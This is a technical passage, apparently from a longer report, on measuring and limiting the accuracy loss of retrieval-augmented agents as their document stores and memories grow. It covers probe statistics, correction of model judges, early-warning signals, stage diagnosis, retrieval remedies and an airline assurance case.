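*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this version of the test for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. The paper also reports how many marks change when the model stays the same. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B on the same 25,282 benchmark questions, with the same settings and no deliberate randomness, changed 1.3 percent of the marks. Switching hardware or serving software changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent. The cause is rounding error, which accumulates differently from run to run. Overall accuracy barely moved, because about as many answers turned right as turned wrong. Some changed marks are therefore normal,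 and the warning sign is an imbalance between answers turning right and answers turning wrong. An agent that searches in several steps probably changes its answers more often than a model answering a benchmark.

A loss confined to one subject can disappear in the total. To look for one, Kübler and colleagues calculate a score for each category of question,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and test the largest. Suppose 10 of the 26 changed marks were on refund questions, 9 turning wrong and 1 turning right. Then z is 2.5 for refunds and 1.5 for everything else. The highest of several scores is often large by luck, so the test simulates coin tosses for every category and counts how often the highest simulated score reaches the observed one.

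### How many answers a comparison needs

Statisticians usually plan a test to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the operator grades a fresh random sample of answers in each period, the number needed per period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

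where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level (counting changes in either direction) and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a fall from 85 to 80 percent, n is about 900. For probes run twice, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)²

where f is the share of probes whose marks change. If 7 percent turn wrong and 2 percent turn right, f is 0.09 and n is about 280.

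| Change in accuracy | Probes turning wrong / right | Fresh answers per period | Paired probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 80% | 7% / 2% | 900 | 280 |
| 85% to 80% | 12% / 7% | 900 | 600 |
| 85% to 82.3% | 3.9% / 1.2% | 2,900 | 550 |

The second row is for an erratic agent. The fall is the same size, but more marks change in both directions, so the operator needs twice as many probes to detect it. The third row shows the loss from one doubling of the store at 9 points per tenfold increase, the rate for BM25 in the simulated company archive. If the store takes a year to double, the loss is about 0.2 points a month, which no realistic probe set could detect by comparing each month with the last. The operator should therefore also compare every run with the launch baseline.

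Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent significance level would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one in a year. Monthly comparisons with a shared baseline are not independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. The operator can use a stricter significance level or confirm each alarm with a second set of probes.

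The formulas assume that the probes are independent. If 280 probes come from only 40 documents, one new document that outranks a popular manual can make several probes fail at once, so the effective sample is smaller than 280.

One way to save money is to drop probes whose marks never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of them got the same mark every time. Dropping those questions cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 86 to 89 percent of the changed marks in two tests of cheaper model versions. This is riskier for a growing store, because stability under random noise is little evidence of stability as documents are added. A probe may get the same mark in ten runs today because its gold document ranks first by a wide margin, and still fail next year when the store contains closer competing documents.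 Removing such probes also leaves a set that no longer reflects users' accuracy.

### Keeping the probes valid

An answer key can go out of date as easily as a document. If the refund limit rises from $400 to $500 and nobody updates the key, an agent that finds the new policy is marked wrong. An agent that still retrieves last year's policy is marked right, even though this is the failure the monitoring is supposed to detect.

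AgingBench avoids this by recording every version of each answer and the session in which it took effect. The correct answer at any checkpoint is the latest version written before that checkpoint. The benchmark also asks questions of the same form about facts that never change. An operator can do both. If accuracy falls on changed facts but holds on unchanged ones, the agent is probably choosing old versions. If it falls on both, the more likely cause is that added documents are competing with the relevant ones in general, or that the model has changed.

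The probes must also leave the store unchanged. If the agent saves its answers, each probe becomes a memory entry, and the next run would test whether the agent can find its own earlier answer. In AgingBench, the agent can read its memory during a check but cannot write to it. A company can do the same by running probes against a read-only copy of the store.

When a probe's gold document leaves the store, the operator has to retire the probe or keep it as an unanswerable question on which the agent should abstain. New documents need new probes, and these have no launch results to pair with later ones, so the operator should report these probes separately until they have a baseline.

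Even a well-maintained probe set covers only the questions its writers thought of. Agents also tend to answer direct questions about stored facts more reliably than they use those facts during a task, as the AgingBench results showed, so some probes should be requests for work, such as drafting an e-mail that depends on a stored fact. If engineers repeatedly adjust the retriever until the probes pass, the probe score will rise more than the accuracy users experience. A reserve set that the engineers never see would reveal the difference.

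### Grading real answers

A random sample of live traffic contains users' real questions in their own words. To grade the agent's answers, the operator needs logs of questions, answers and retrieved text, and people who can establish the right answers. Grading gives an estimate of accuracy for that period. If 85 percent of 900 graded answers are correct, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. Grading 900 answers at five minutes each takes 75 hours.

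A grader who sees only the answer and its cited passage will approve a refund limit from last year's policy, because the passage supports it. Graders therefore have to search for the current policy themselves, preferably with a different tool from the agent's, since the same retriever may miss the same document.

Accuracy on the sample can also change because the questions changed, not just the agent, and probes help to separate the two. If live accuracy falls but probe accuracy doesn't, the operator should first check for new subjects and new wording in the questions. If probe accuracy falls but live accuracy doesn't, new documents or easier questions may be hiding a loss on old material.

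### Correcting a model judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few human hours, but its pass rate is not the agent's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that evaluations commonly report the raw pass rate anyway, without a confidence interval. If θ is the true accuracy, then

judge's pass rate = θ × P(pass | right) + (1 − θ) × P(pass | wrong)

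If a lenient judge passes 95 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, a fall in true accuracy from 85 to 80 percent lowers the pass rate only from 86.8 to 84 percent. The pass rate is higher than the true accuracy and falls just over half as much.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects this with a small sample that people have also graded:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on the large sample − (judge's pass rate on the small sample − human pass rate on the small sample)

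Suppose the judge passes 84 percent of 5,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 300 answers, it passes 85 percent and human reviewers pass 81 percent. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high, so the corrected accuracy is 80 percent.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. With n answers graded only by the judge, m graded by both, true accuracy θ and judge's pass rate p, it is

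variance = p(1 − p)/n + [D − (θ − p)²]/m

where D is the share of answers on which the judge and the human disagree. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers. The second depends on how often the judge is wrong, and only more human grades or a better judge can reduce it.

They compare PPI with two alternatives. PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, solves the pass-rate equation for θ using the judge's error rates on the human-graded sample. Their formulas give these margins of error, in percentage points, for a true accuracy of 80 percent, 300 human grades and 5,000 judged answers. The accurate judge passes 97 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones.

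| Method | Lenient judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| PPI | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.3 | 2.9 |

With the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human grades alone. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With 300 human grades per period and no judge, an operator has about a 37 percent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 80 percent. Adding 5,000 answers graded by the accurate judge in each period raises that chance to about 77 percent. But an agent that handles 200 questions a week needs 25 weeks to produce 5,000 answers, so the method suits busy systems.

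Reusing the correction from one human-graded sample at launch for years can badly mislead operators if the judge's error rates differ between the systems compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this problem. It summarises a judge by Youden's J, which is P(pass | right) minus P(pass | wrong), so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using a single correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

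Fiedler compared two models, but a growing store could cause the same problem over time. At launch, wrong answers may come from unrelated documents, and the judge may pass only 10 percent of them. Later, wrong answers may come from old versions of the right document and look more convincing, so the judge may pass 40 percent. If it passes 95 percent of right answers throughout, its pass rate rises from 82.3 to 84 percent while true accuracy falls from 85 to 80 percent. An operator who still added the launch correction of 2.75 points would estimate the later accuracy at about 87 percent and conclude that the agent had improved. Collecting new human grades in each period prevents this error and shows whether J is changing.

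*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers an alternative for an operator who wants a yes-or-no verdict. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-graded sample and uses them in a test that controls the rate of false alarms. The operator would need to re-estimate those error rates just as regularly.

### Signals that need no grading

Every search leaves scores and rankings in the logs, and researchers have long tried to use them to predict whether the search worked, a task called query performance prediction. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested five such predictors on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which Llama 3 8B answered using the top two passages. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and answer quality, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

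| Signal | BM25 | BM25, then reranking | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the scores | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Highest score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| How tightly the question and results cluster | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Similarity among top results, compared with lower ones | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Model trained to predict ranking quality | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

None of these signals is strong enough to identify individual wrong answers. Combining them with measures of how improbable the text is under the reader model gave better predictions than any single signal. The corpus stayed fixed, so the test does not show whether a given signal value still means the same thing as a store grows. The highest score is a particular concern because, in exact dense retrieval, an added document can raise it but never lower it.

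In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of prediction to queries written by two agents that search repeatedly. Searches predicted to do better tended to go with better final answers. They treat this as a possible signal to guide the agent, but did not test it as an alarm.

Disagreement between retrievers is another possible warning sign. If BM25 and dense retrieval return mostly different documents, at least one of them may be missing the right one. But they can also agree on the same outdated policy. Ding and colleagues used agreement between retrievers, along with score margins and several other logged signals, to decide how much weight to give each retriever for each question. With the embedding model it was trained on, their selector ranked the right memory above its rivals 14 percentage points more often than a fixed blend did. With three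 other embedding models, the same selector did 0.3 to 5 points worse than the blend. After retraining for each model, it beat the blend again, though by only 0.3 points for one of them. They did not test disagreement on its own as a predictor of errors, but an alarm based on such signals would probably need retuning whenever the embedding model changed.

Checks on the finished answer also miss errors. Repeating a question to look for disagreement cannot detect an error that recurs every time, and more repeats do not help much. On one set of questions in Julka's tests, 79 percent of dense retrieval's errors were identical across five attempts, and in a check with 20 attempts, 68 percent still were. Julka also tested whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. On a clinical dataset, 74 percent of answers were rated neutral because no passage supported or contradicted them. A third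 check looked for a path between the question and the answer in a graph of the documents' contents. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as riskier 76 percent of the time on the dataset used to tune it, but only 38 percent of the time on another, which is worse than guessing.

An empty search result is easier to interpret. When Julka disabled the system's fallback searches on the clinical questions, all 48 wrong answers that repeated identically followed searches that returned nothing, and the model had answered from memory. Logging empty results would have flagged all of them. In the ordinary configuration, however, none of the 89 identically repeated errors with a usable log followed an empty search.

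The abstention rate takes almost no effort to track, and a rise in it is a reason to investigate. In the earlier worked example, it rose from 0.5 to 5 percent as recall fell from 97.5 to 75 percent, and about 200 answers per period would be enough to detect that increase. But if the agent also abstained on a tenth of the questions whose documents it had retrieved, the same loss of recall would raise the rate only from 10.25 to 12.5 percent, which takes about 3,100 answers per period to detect. If the agent became less willing to abstain as closer distractors arrived, the rate might not rise at all, so a steady rate is not evidence that recall has held up.

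These weak signals may be most useful for choosing which answers people grade. Suppose a signal flags 10 percent of answers, and 40 percent of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Graders who read only flagged answers would find many errors but would put the overall error rate at 40 percent. If they instead grade a random sample from each group and weight the results by each group's share of traffic, they can estimate the true rate, which is 17.5 percent. Running the signals on a fixed set of probes also helps, because changes in users' questions then cannot affect the signals.

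### Statistics of the store as an early warning

If entries in a memory become more alike before accuracy falls, an operator could measure the store itself and get a warning without asking any questions. Earlier researchers had proposed mean similarity as a sign that a memory was filling up:

ρ = average cosine similarity over all pairs of stored entries

*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* tested this idea on 805 saved snapshots of agent memories. The snapshots came from 154 runs with 13 memory methods, on tasks such as simulated household chores, online shopping and everyday apps. Many snapshots also had a record of how well the agent did on a fixed set of tasks at that point.

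Before looking at those accuracy records, the researchers registered 14 statistics and the direction in which each should move if the memory was deteriorating. Some described the entries, such as ρ, the share of near-duplicates and the average distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour. Others described retrieval, such as how often different questions brought up the same entries and how far the top result's score stood above the rest. A third group described links between entries. The researchers then used an algorithm to find when each statistic first turned and when accuracy first turned, and calculated

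lead = tasks completed when accuracy turned − tasks completed when the statistic turned

To give useful warning, a statistic must turn before accuracy does. No registered statistic reliably did so after correction for the number of tests. The best candidate was nearest-neighbour distance, with a median lead of 50 tasks, but its p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.105 after the correction. The median lead for ρ was zero.

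However, the test had little statistical power. Only 82 runs had usable records of both the memory and its accuracy, and the algorithm found both turning points in at most 18 of them for any statistic. It found both in seven runs for ρ and in none for some other statistics. The test could easily have missed a real but moderate warning signal.

A second analysis measured leads from the checkpoint just after accuracy peaked, which gave more usable runs. Nine of the statistics now turned significantly earlier than that checkpoint. Nearest-neighbour distance led by 50 tasks, and two measures of how often retrieval returned the same entries led by 92 to 100, though in only 9 to 13 runs. But simple counts of entries and tokens also led by 50 tasks. Most of the evidence came from two of the six task settings, and the checkpoint just after a peak may not be the start of a decline. In a separate comparison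 of 108 series, accuracy moved before the statistic about twice as often as after it.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the snapshots to predict whether an agent would soon do worse than one with no memory, and applied them unchanged to new runs of up to 5,000 crafting tasks. Memories with a size limit showed no collapse, yet 273 of 480 predictions for them (56.9 percent) were false alarms. One other memory's success rate fell to zero. At the checkpoints after that, the classifiers detected the failure in only 13 of 72 predictions (18 percent). The simpler of the two classifier types raised false alarms 70 percent of the time and detected none of the failures.

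The failed memory had no size limit, and the agent put all of it into every prompt. The success rate was already only 4 to 8 percent up to task 2,000, and zero from task 2,250 onward, after the memory had outgrown the model's 272,000-token limit. A straight line through the first two token counts predicted that the memory would pass the limit at task 2,055, close to the estimated crossing at task 2,102. The model also rejected 2,400 requests as too long, so an ordinary error log would have caught the overflow.

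This was a hard test for the classifiers because the new runs used different tasks, models and memory designs, and the retrieval statistics were unavailable. Each run also used a single task order, so gradual losses in the size-limited memories are still possible. The study covers agents' own memories, so it is only indirect evidence about document archives. The dilution measure from the Wyoming archive has not had a comparable test as an early warning. For now, an operator has no good reason to prefer an elaborate statistic to a count of entries and tokens, and neither can replace measuring accuracy.

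### Finding which stage has failed

When accuracy falls, the quickest way for the operator to find out what to repair is to check the logs for whether the gold document reached the reader on each failed probe. If it didn't, retrieval failed. Otherwise, the reader misused the document. This check can overestimate how well the reader performs, because questions whose documents are easy to find may also be easy to answer.

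AgingBench supplies the missing material to every question instead. It runs the same probes three times on the same store:

1. The agent works normally.
2. A perfect retriever replaces the agent's own and returns the stored entries that hold the answer.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original history, which bypasses both what it wrote and what it would have retrieved.

The differences in accuracy point to the faulty stage:

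retrieval loss = accuracy in run 2 − accuracy in run 1

writing loss = accuracy in run 3 − accuracy in run 2

use loss = 100% − accuracy in run 3

The three add up to the agent's total error rate. In a document archive, the writing stage converts documents into chunks, which can scramble a table or separate a rule from its exceptions. Run 2 would supply the right chunks, and run 3 would supply the original pages.

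Doing this at launch and again later shows which loss has grown. In an invented case, accuracy fell from 85 to 80 percent.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, agent as deployed | 85% | 80% |
| Run 2, perfect retrieval | 92% | 91% |
| Run 3, original text | 95% | 95% |
| Retrieval loss | 7 points | 11 points |
| Writing loss | 3 points | 4 points |
| Use loss | 5 points | 5 points |

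Four of the five lost points come from retrieval, so a stronger reader would probably help little. The one-point rise in writing loss is about three of the 280 probes and could be due to chance.

The substitutes need careful design. AgingBench's perfect retriever returns competing entries along with the right one, without marking which is right. If it returned only the right entry, it would also remove the reader's confusion between versions, and the errors from that confusion would be wrongly attributed to retrieval. The misattribution could be large, since a single outdated statement cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by more than half in the earlier test.

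Some agents put their whole memory in the prompt, so they have no retriever to replace. For these, AgingBench skips run 2 and checks whether the value is still in the memory text. A missing value counts as a writing fault, and a value that is present but overlooked by the agent counts as a retrieval loss.

When operators make a planned change, such as replacing the model that writes the memory, they need to compare the changed agent with a paired run without the change, as AgingBench's maintenance test does. Otherwise, a fact lost in the change looks like any other failure in writing the memory.

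*Your Agents Are Aging Too* presents its results as evidence of which stage is likely at fault, not as an exact measure of how much each stage contributes. The stages interact, since a vaguely written note is also harder to retrieve. The measured use loss is probably too low, because the main probes are direct questions that need only a short answer. The method requires known answers and gold documents, so it works on probes and on live questions that somebody has already researched, but not on ordinary traffic.

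## Design changes that limit the loss

A design change only helps if it fixes the stage that is failing. Better search won't help an agent that already has the current policy in its prompt but follows last year's copy, and if the agent never finds the policy at all, removing old versions won't help.

### Ranked search for agents

On the company archive, the file-searching agent lost more accuracy than any other system. To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced its file tools with a BM25 search of the whole corpus. Each search returned the five best chunks, and the agent could then read further in those documents or search again in different words. Only the tools and the instructions describing them changed, while the model, harness and 80-call limit stayed the same. The first search always used the user's original question, so the agent started from the same results as a single BM25 search.

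The table shows the results for the same 150 questions at two corpus sizes. The last two columns are for the full corpus.

| System | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Found a gold document | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6% | 5,800 |
| Agent searching files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
| Agent searching with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

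The fault lay in finding documents, not in reading them. The file-searching agent scored 85.9 when it found a gold document, which implies an average of about 5.6 when it did not. If BM25 had changed only the hit rate, the new score would have been

0.78 × 85.9 + 0.22 × 5.6 = 68.2

The measured score was 69.4, so better document retrieval can account for nearly all of the gain. This estimate is rough because questions whose documents are easiest to find may also be easier to answer.

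Ranked search cut the agent's token use by almost 90 percent. The agent still used about 17 times as many tokens as a single BM25 search, but it scored 14.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 20 points).

RARG, the agent from *A New Role for Relevance*, still uses text search but goes through the files in order of relevance. On 100,000 documents, its best version needed 24 tool calls per question to reach 84 percent correct, while an agent with unrestricted file search needed 99 to reach 78 percent. Searching in this order is slower, because the software has to search files one at a time to preserve it.

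### Searching part of the store

Another way to repair retrieval is to reduce the number of competing documents. For a question about road design in the Wyoming archive, the retriever could search the 1,366 chunks assigned to that subject instead of all 88,907. Subedi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In hard scoping, a router assigns the question to one category, and the retriever searches only that category. In soft scoping, the retriever searches both the whole store and the few categories whose average vectors are closest to the question, then merges the results.

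The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Composite-9 combines nine public sources that stand in for workplace documents such as e-mail, chat and bug reports.

| Questions | Whole store | Hard scoping | Soft scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming archive | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Composite-9 | 78.2 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.4 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

Hard scoping lowered correctness by 21.8 points on Composite-9, where questions never name their source and the router chose the right source only 33 percent of the time. Soft scoping never significantly lowered correctness, and its gain on Composite-9 was barely significant. However, it made answers on Composite-9 and MMLU-Pro less faithful to the retrieved text.

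How good a router has to be depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 70 percent of the time when it searches the whole store, 80 percent when it searches the right category and 10 percent when it searches the wrong one. If the router is right with probability r, hard scoping helps only when

80r + 10(1 − r) > 70

which requires r to be above 86 percent. Wyoming's keyword router chose correctly for 47 percent of labelled questions, and a trained classifier for about 76 percent.

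Scoping improved retrieval precision on the Wyoming questions. In the production system, letting a language model choose the category raised the share of the top ten chunks that came from the right category from 77 to 85 percent. The share of correct answers did not change significantly, going from 25.5 to 24.1 percent. Like the dilution measure, precision by category does not account for whether a chunk comes from the right year's manual.

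Scoping may help small categories more than the average suggests. In an analysis of 147 Wyoming questions, scoping raised correctness by about 22 points more for a category with a tenth as many chunks. With the production embeddings, the difference was 16 points and could be due to chance. A short manual in a growing archive is therefore a good candidate for scoping. Large categories benefit less, since the search for an answer about crashes would still cover a third of the archive.

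An organisation can try this without hand-made categories. When Subedi and colleagues grouped the Wyoming documents automatically by their embeddings, a router trained on the groups was 75 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for one trained on the official categories.

### Hybrid retrieval and reranking

Hybrid retrieval combines lexical and dense rankings, in the hope that each will find documents the other misses. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each document the score

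score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

where the sum covers every list in which the document appears. A document ranked first in one list and absent from the other scores 1/61. A document ranked 61st in both scores 2/121, which is slightly higher. Fusion therefore works well when both retrievers rank the gold document reasonably high, and can bury it when one of them misses it.

The benefit of hybrid search varies between collections. On about 5,100 documents, Levy and colleagues found that it raised nDCG@10 by 0.037 from a baseline of 0.412 and added 40 milliseconds per question. On the Wyoming archive, fusion raised correctness from 25.5 to 27.0 percent, which was not a significant change. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) used 500,000 Wikipedia passages and reported a slightly lower top-five hit rate for hybrid search (14.9 percent) than for dense retrieval alone (16.3 percent).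 The collections differ in too many ways to attribute the varying results to size.

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each search result and reorders the results. It is too slow to run on a whole store, so it usually processes only the first few dozen results. In tests by Levy and colleagues, a reranker raised nDCG@10 by 0.084 and added 180 milliseconds of latency.

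A reranker cannot recover a document that the first search left out. Suppose each other document has a one-in-a-million chance of outranking the gold document, as in the earlier ranking example. In a store of about 4.7 million documents, the gold document falls outside the top 5 half the time. At about 50 million, it falls outside the top 50 half the time. Even a perfect reranker that reads 50 candidates only delays the same loss until the store is about ten times larger.

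In *A New Role for Relevance*, reordering the matching excerpts raised accuracy by 3 points with 100,000 documents and by 1 point with a million. The test used only 100 questions, so the difference between these gains may be due to chance.

A general-purpose reranker may help little when a store grows mainly through new editions. Subedi and colleagues used a reranker to choose the best ten of 30 candidates. Correctness rose by 3 to 4 points on Composite-9, MultiHop-RAG and a set of financial questions, but did not improve on the Wyoming archive, where faithfulness fell by 6.5 points. On that archive, the reranker promoted chunks that were on the right topic but from the wrong year or version.

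A reranker should be compared with no reranking. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) tested retrieval in several specialist fields. On 750 questions, an off-the-shelf reranker made no measurable difference, while a version adapted to the material raised the ranking score by 0.047. On a set of 2,580 questions, the off-the-shelf reranker raised the score by 0.032. A company with only a few hundred test questions could easily miss a gain of that size.

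### Retraining the retriever or rewriting the index

Developers can also train the embedding model on the store's own subject. Venugopal and colleagues did this for the patent corpus with many near misses and raised Qwen3-Embedding's nDCG@10 from 0.232 to 0.409. The tuned models kept their advantage in a test that varied corpus size. The training set had 44,413 questions, each paired with a correct passage and a similar but incorrect one. Few companies have such a set, but a language model can generate one, as was done in this study.

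M-RAG changes how documents are indexed. When a document arrives, a language model writes a series of records, each with a short key of about 20 tokens and a longer passage of evidence. The retriever searches the keys and passes the matching evidence to the model that answers the question. As more documents were added around the right one, this design lost much less of its score than retrieval with ordinary chunks did. Sun and colleagues put the cost of writing the records at about $0.56 per million tokens. Adding new documents does not require rebuilding the old records.

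The records pointed back to more than 99.8 percent of source paragraphs on average, but a record can point to a paragraph and still omit one of its facts. Some facts may therefore be lost when the records are written rather than during search, and a test of paragraph coverage would not detect that loss.

### Removing or dating old versions

Removing an outdated version from the searchable store helps at two stages, because the old version can no longer outrank the current one or mislead the reader. Ding and colleagues did not test deletion, but their travel-planning experiment suggests that perfectly removing the eight conflicting memories would have recovered 44 to 50 points.

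Repeated entries are also worth removing. Eight repeats of the old preference pushed the right memory out of the top three in 17 of 50 cases with BM25 and in 26 with dense retrieval. The repeats didn't help even when the agent was supposed to keep the old preference.

Deletion makes some questions unanswerable, however. Of the 200 Wyoming test questions, 27 ask for a comparison between versions, and a customer disputing an old charge needs the policy that applied at the time. An alternative is to keep every version, record when it took effect and when it expired, and search only those for which

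start date ≤ date the question is about < end date

For most questions that date is today. Filtering by date is a form of hard scoping, so it fails in the same way. If somebody wrongly marks the current policy as expired, the agent cannot find it. The filter is worthwhile only if wrong dates cause fewer errors than old versions would without it.

Showing the reader both versions with labels is safer but less effective, since old values marked as old still misled the small model in Yadav's test. The label should give both the time the old version stopped applying and what replaced it, because dates alone made little difference in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

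Version records also don't cover copies of the old limit in the agent's e-mails, which have no expiry date. A filter for near-duplicates is a poor substitute, because the $400 and $500 policies may be nearly identical, and their similarity doesn't show which is in force. Subedi and colleagues tried such a filter on the evidence their multi-step agent collected, and the agent's answers did not become more faithful.

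### Limits on memory size

Limiting the size of an agent's own memory removes competing entries and keeps the memory small enough to fit in the prompt. This improves retrieval and reading but makes storage less reliable, because the agent has to delete or condense entries to stay within the limit.

Suppose an agent writes 20 notes per session and deletes the oldest once it has 500. Each note then lasts 25 sessions. A library number that the user mentioned once in session 3 is gone by session 28, although it may still be correct. A brand that comes up every week stays because the agent keeps writing it down.

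Limiting the knowledge store is worthwhile only if the gain in retrieval outweighs the loss of discarded facts. In AgingBench, an agent that kept every exchange fell from 95 percent accuracy on facts to 58 percent by the last session. A limit that restored 95 percent accuracy on the remaining facts would have to keep at least 61 percent of all facts to break even (58/95). Two of the benchmark's space-saving designs, running on a different model, kept 44 and 3 percent.

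An entry's age is also a poor predictor of harm, since conflicting memories harmed the travel-planning agent far more than unrelated ones did. An agent that deletes replaced values first should therefore benefit more from each deletion, and keep more of the facts that never changed, than one that deletes the oldest entries first.

But the agent has to recognise when a value has been replaced. A traveller who asks for an aisle seat on one flight may still prefer window seats. If the agent treated that request as a changed preference and deleted the older one, the mistake would be permanent. A false memory worded as an authoritative correction could also cause the agent to discard a true value. The agent could recover from such mistakes if it moved replaced entries to an archive and searched it only for questions about the past. This would need more storage and a second search.

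### Testing the remedy at full size

These remedies slow the loss or move it to another stage. The agent with BM25 still lost 20.7 points between the smallest and largest corpora, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in corpus size. On the same questions, a single BM25 search lost about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the file-searching agent lost about 19. In RARG, the loss appeared in the text searches rather than in the ranking.

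Combining remedies also brings less than the sum of their separate gains. Levy and colleagues measured three improvements one at a time, and the gains added up to a 47 percent rise in nDCG@10, but the pipeline that combined them achieved 17 percent. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41 percent. One likely reason is that a reranker already removes some of the poor results that another change would have removed.

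An operator therefore needs to repeat the nested-corpus test on the complete agent, with and without the remedy, up to the largest size the store is likely to reach before the next test, because a gain on a small corpus can disappear as the corpus grows. When Wang and colleagues let an agent search HippoRAG 2's graph index, the agent scored 8.5 points higher than HippoRAG 2 alone on 1,144 documents but 0.6 points lower on 42,587.

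## What an assurance case should say about store growth

An assurance case sets out the grounds for deciding, before an agent goes live, whether its test results are good enough and how long they will stay valid. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. For an agent with a growing store, the argument is the hard part, because it must use tests of the store on one day to support a claim about the months that follow.

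### Why "90 percent accurate" is incomplete

Suppose an airline has an agent that looks up refund rules and drafts replies, which staff check before sending. The airline tests the agent on nested corpora, using 500 questions whose answers are in the store.

| Chunks in the store | Correct | Abstained | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (the pilot) | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
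| 40,000 (today) | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| 80,000 (expected in a year) | 82% | 12% | 6% |

To reach 80,000 chunks, the airline added generated documents in the style of its own.

The claim that the agent is 90 percent accurate was true for the pilot store. With the same model, that figure is six points too high for today's store and eight points too high for next year's. The claim also does not include how many of the remaining answers are silent errors, which doubled from 3 to 6 percent over the tested store sizes.

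The claim has to describe what kinds of documents the store holds as well as how many chunks it contains. In the patent tests by Venugopal and colleagues, the same embedding model did far worse among near misses than among random distractors, although the two corpora were about the same size.

### A worked claim

The airline's claim might look like this.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
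| System | Named versions of the agent software, reader model and embedding model, with five chunks per question. Staff check every draft. |
| Tested range | 5,000 to 80,000 chunks of policies, fare rules and e-mails in English, with up to four versions of any policy |
| Accuracy | At least 78% on questions the store can answer (82% measured at 80,000 chunks, 95% interval 78 to 85) |
| Maximum silent-error rate | 9% of the same questions (6% measured at 80,000 chunks, interval 4 to 8) |
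| Monitoring | 280 probe questions every month, compared with the launch results, and 300 graded live answers every quarter |
| Retest | Before the store passes 80,000 chunks or four versions of a policy, and after any change listed in the next table |
| Fallback | If silent errors pass 9%, the agent stops drafting and staff search the policies themselves until it passes a retest |

The fallback matters because the obvious alternative, restoring an older, smaller copy of the store, would also remove the newest policies. The agent would then give outdated answers with more confidence.

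The argument assumes that the 500 questions resemble the ones staff ask, and that the generated documents compete with the right ones about as strongly as real documents would. The airline should write these assumptions beside the claim. The claim doesn't cover questions that the store cannot answer, which need their own abstention figure.

The airline must also decide how to treat uncertainty about the limit. Among 300 graded answers, 9 percent is 27 silent errors. If the airline acts only at 28 or more, it will miss an agent whose true rate has reached 10 percent in about one of every three quarters. A stricter rule would require the sample to rule out a rate of 9 percent with 95 percent confidence, which allows at most 18 errors. But an agent still at 6 percent would then fail in more than four of every ten quarters. With 500 graded answers, that agent would pass the stricter rule about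 80 percent of the time. The looser rule may be acceptable while staff check every draft.

### What should trigger a retest

| Change | Why the old results may no longer hold | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by a set factor | Every question has more rivals for the top five places | The nested test, extended to a larger size |
| A new source, such as chat | Its documents may closely resemble the right ones | A search for new hard distractors, then all questions |
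| A mass import | It can bring a year's growth in a day, often with near-copies of existing policies | All questions on a private copy of the store, before the import goes live |
| A new embedding model | It changes the ranking for every question | The whole nested test |
| A new memory policy | It may delete facts or let the agent save its own mistakes | Memory tests, compared with a run under the old policy |

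An upgrade needs a retest even when everyone expects an improvement. In AgingBench, moving to a newer model made one memory system lose most of its early facts.

The airline can derive the growth factor from its own measurements. If it will accept a loss of m points between tests, and accuracy falls by s points per tenfold growth, then

permitted growth = 10^(m/s)

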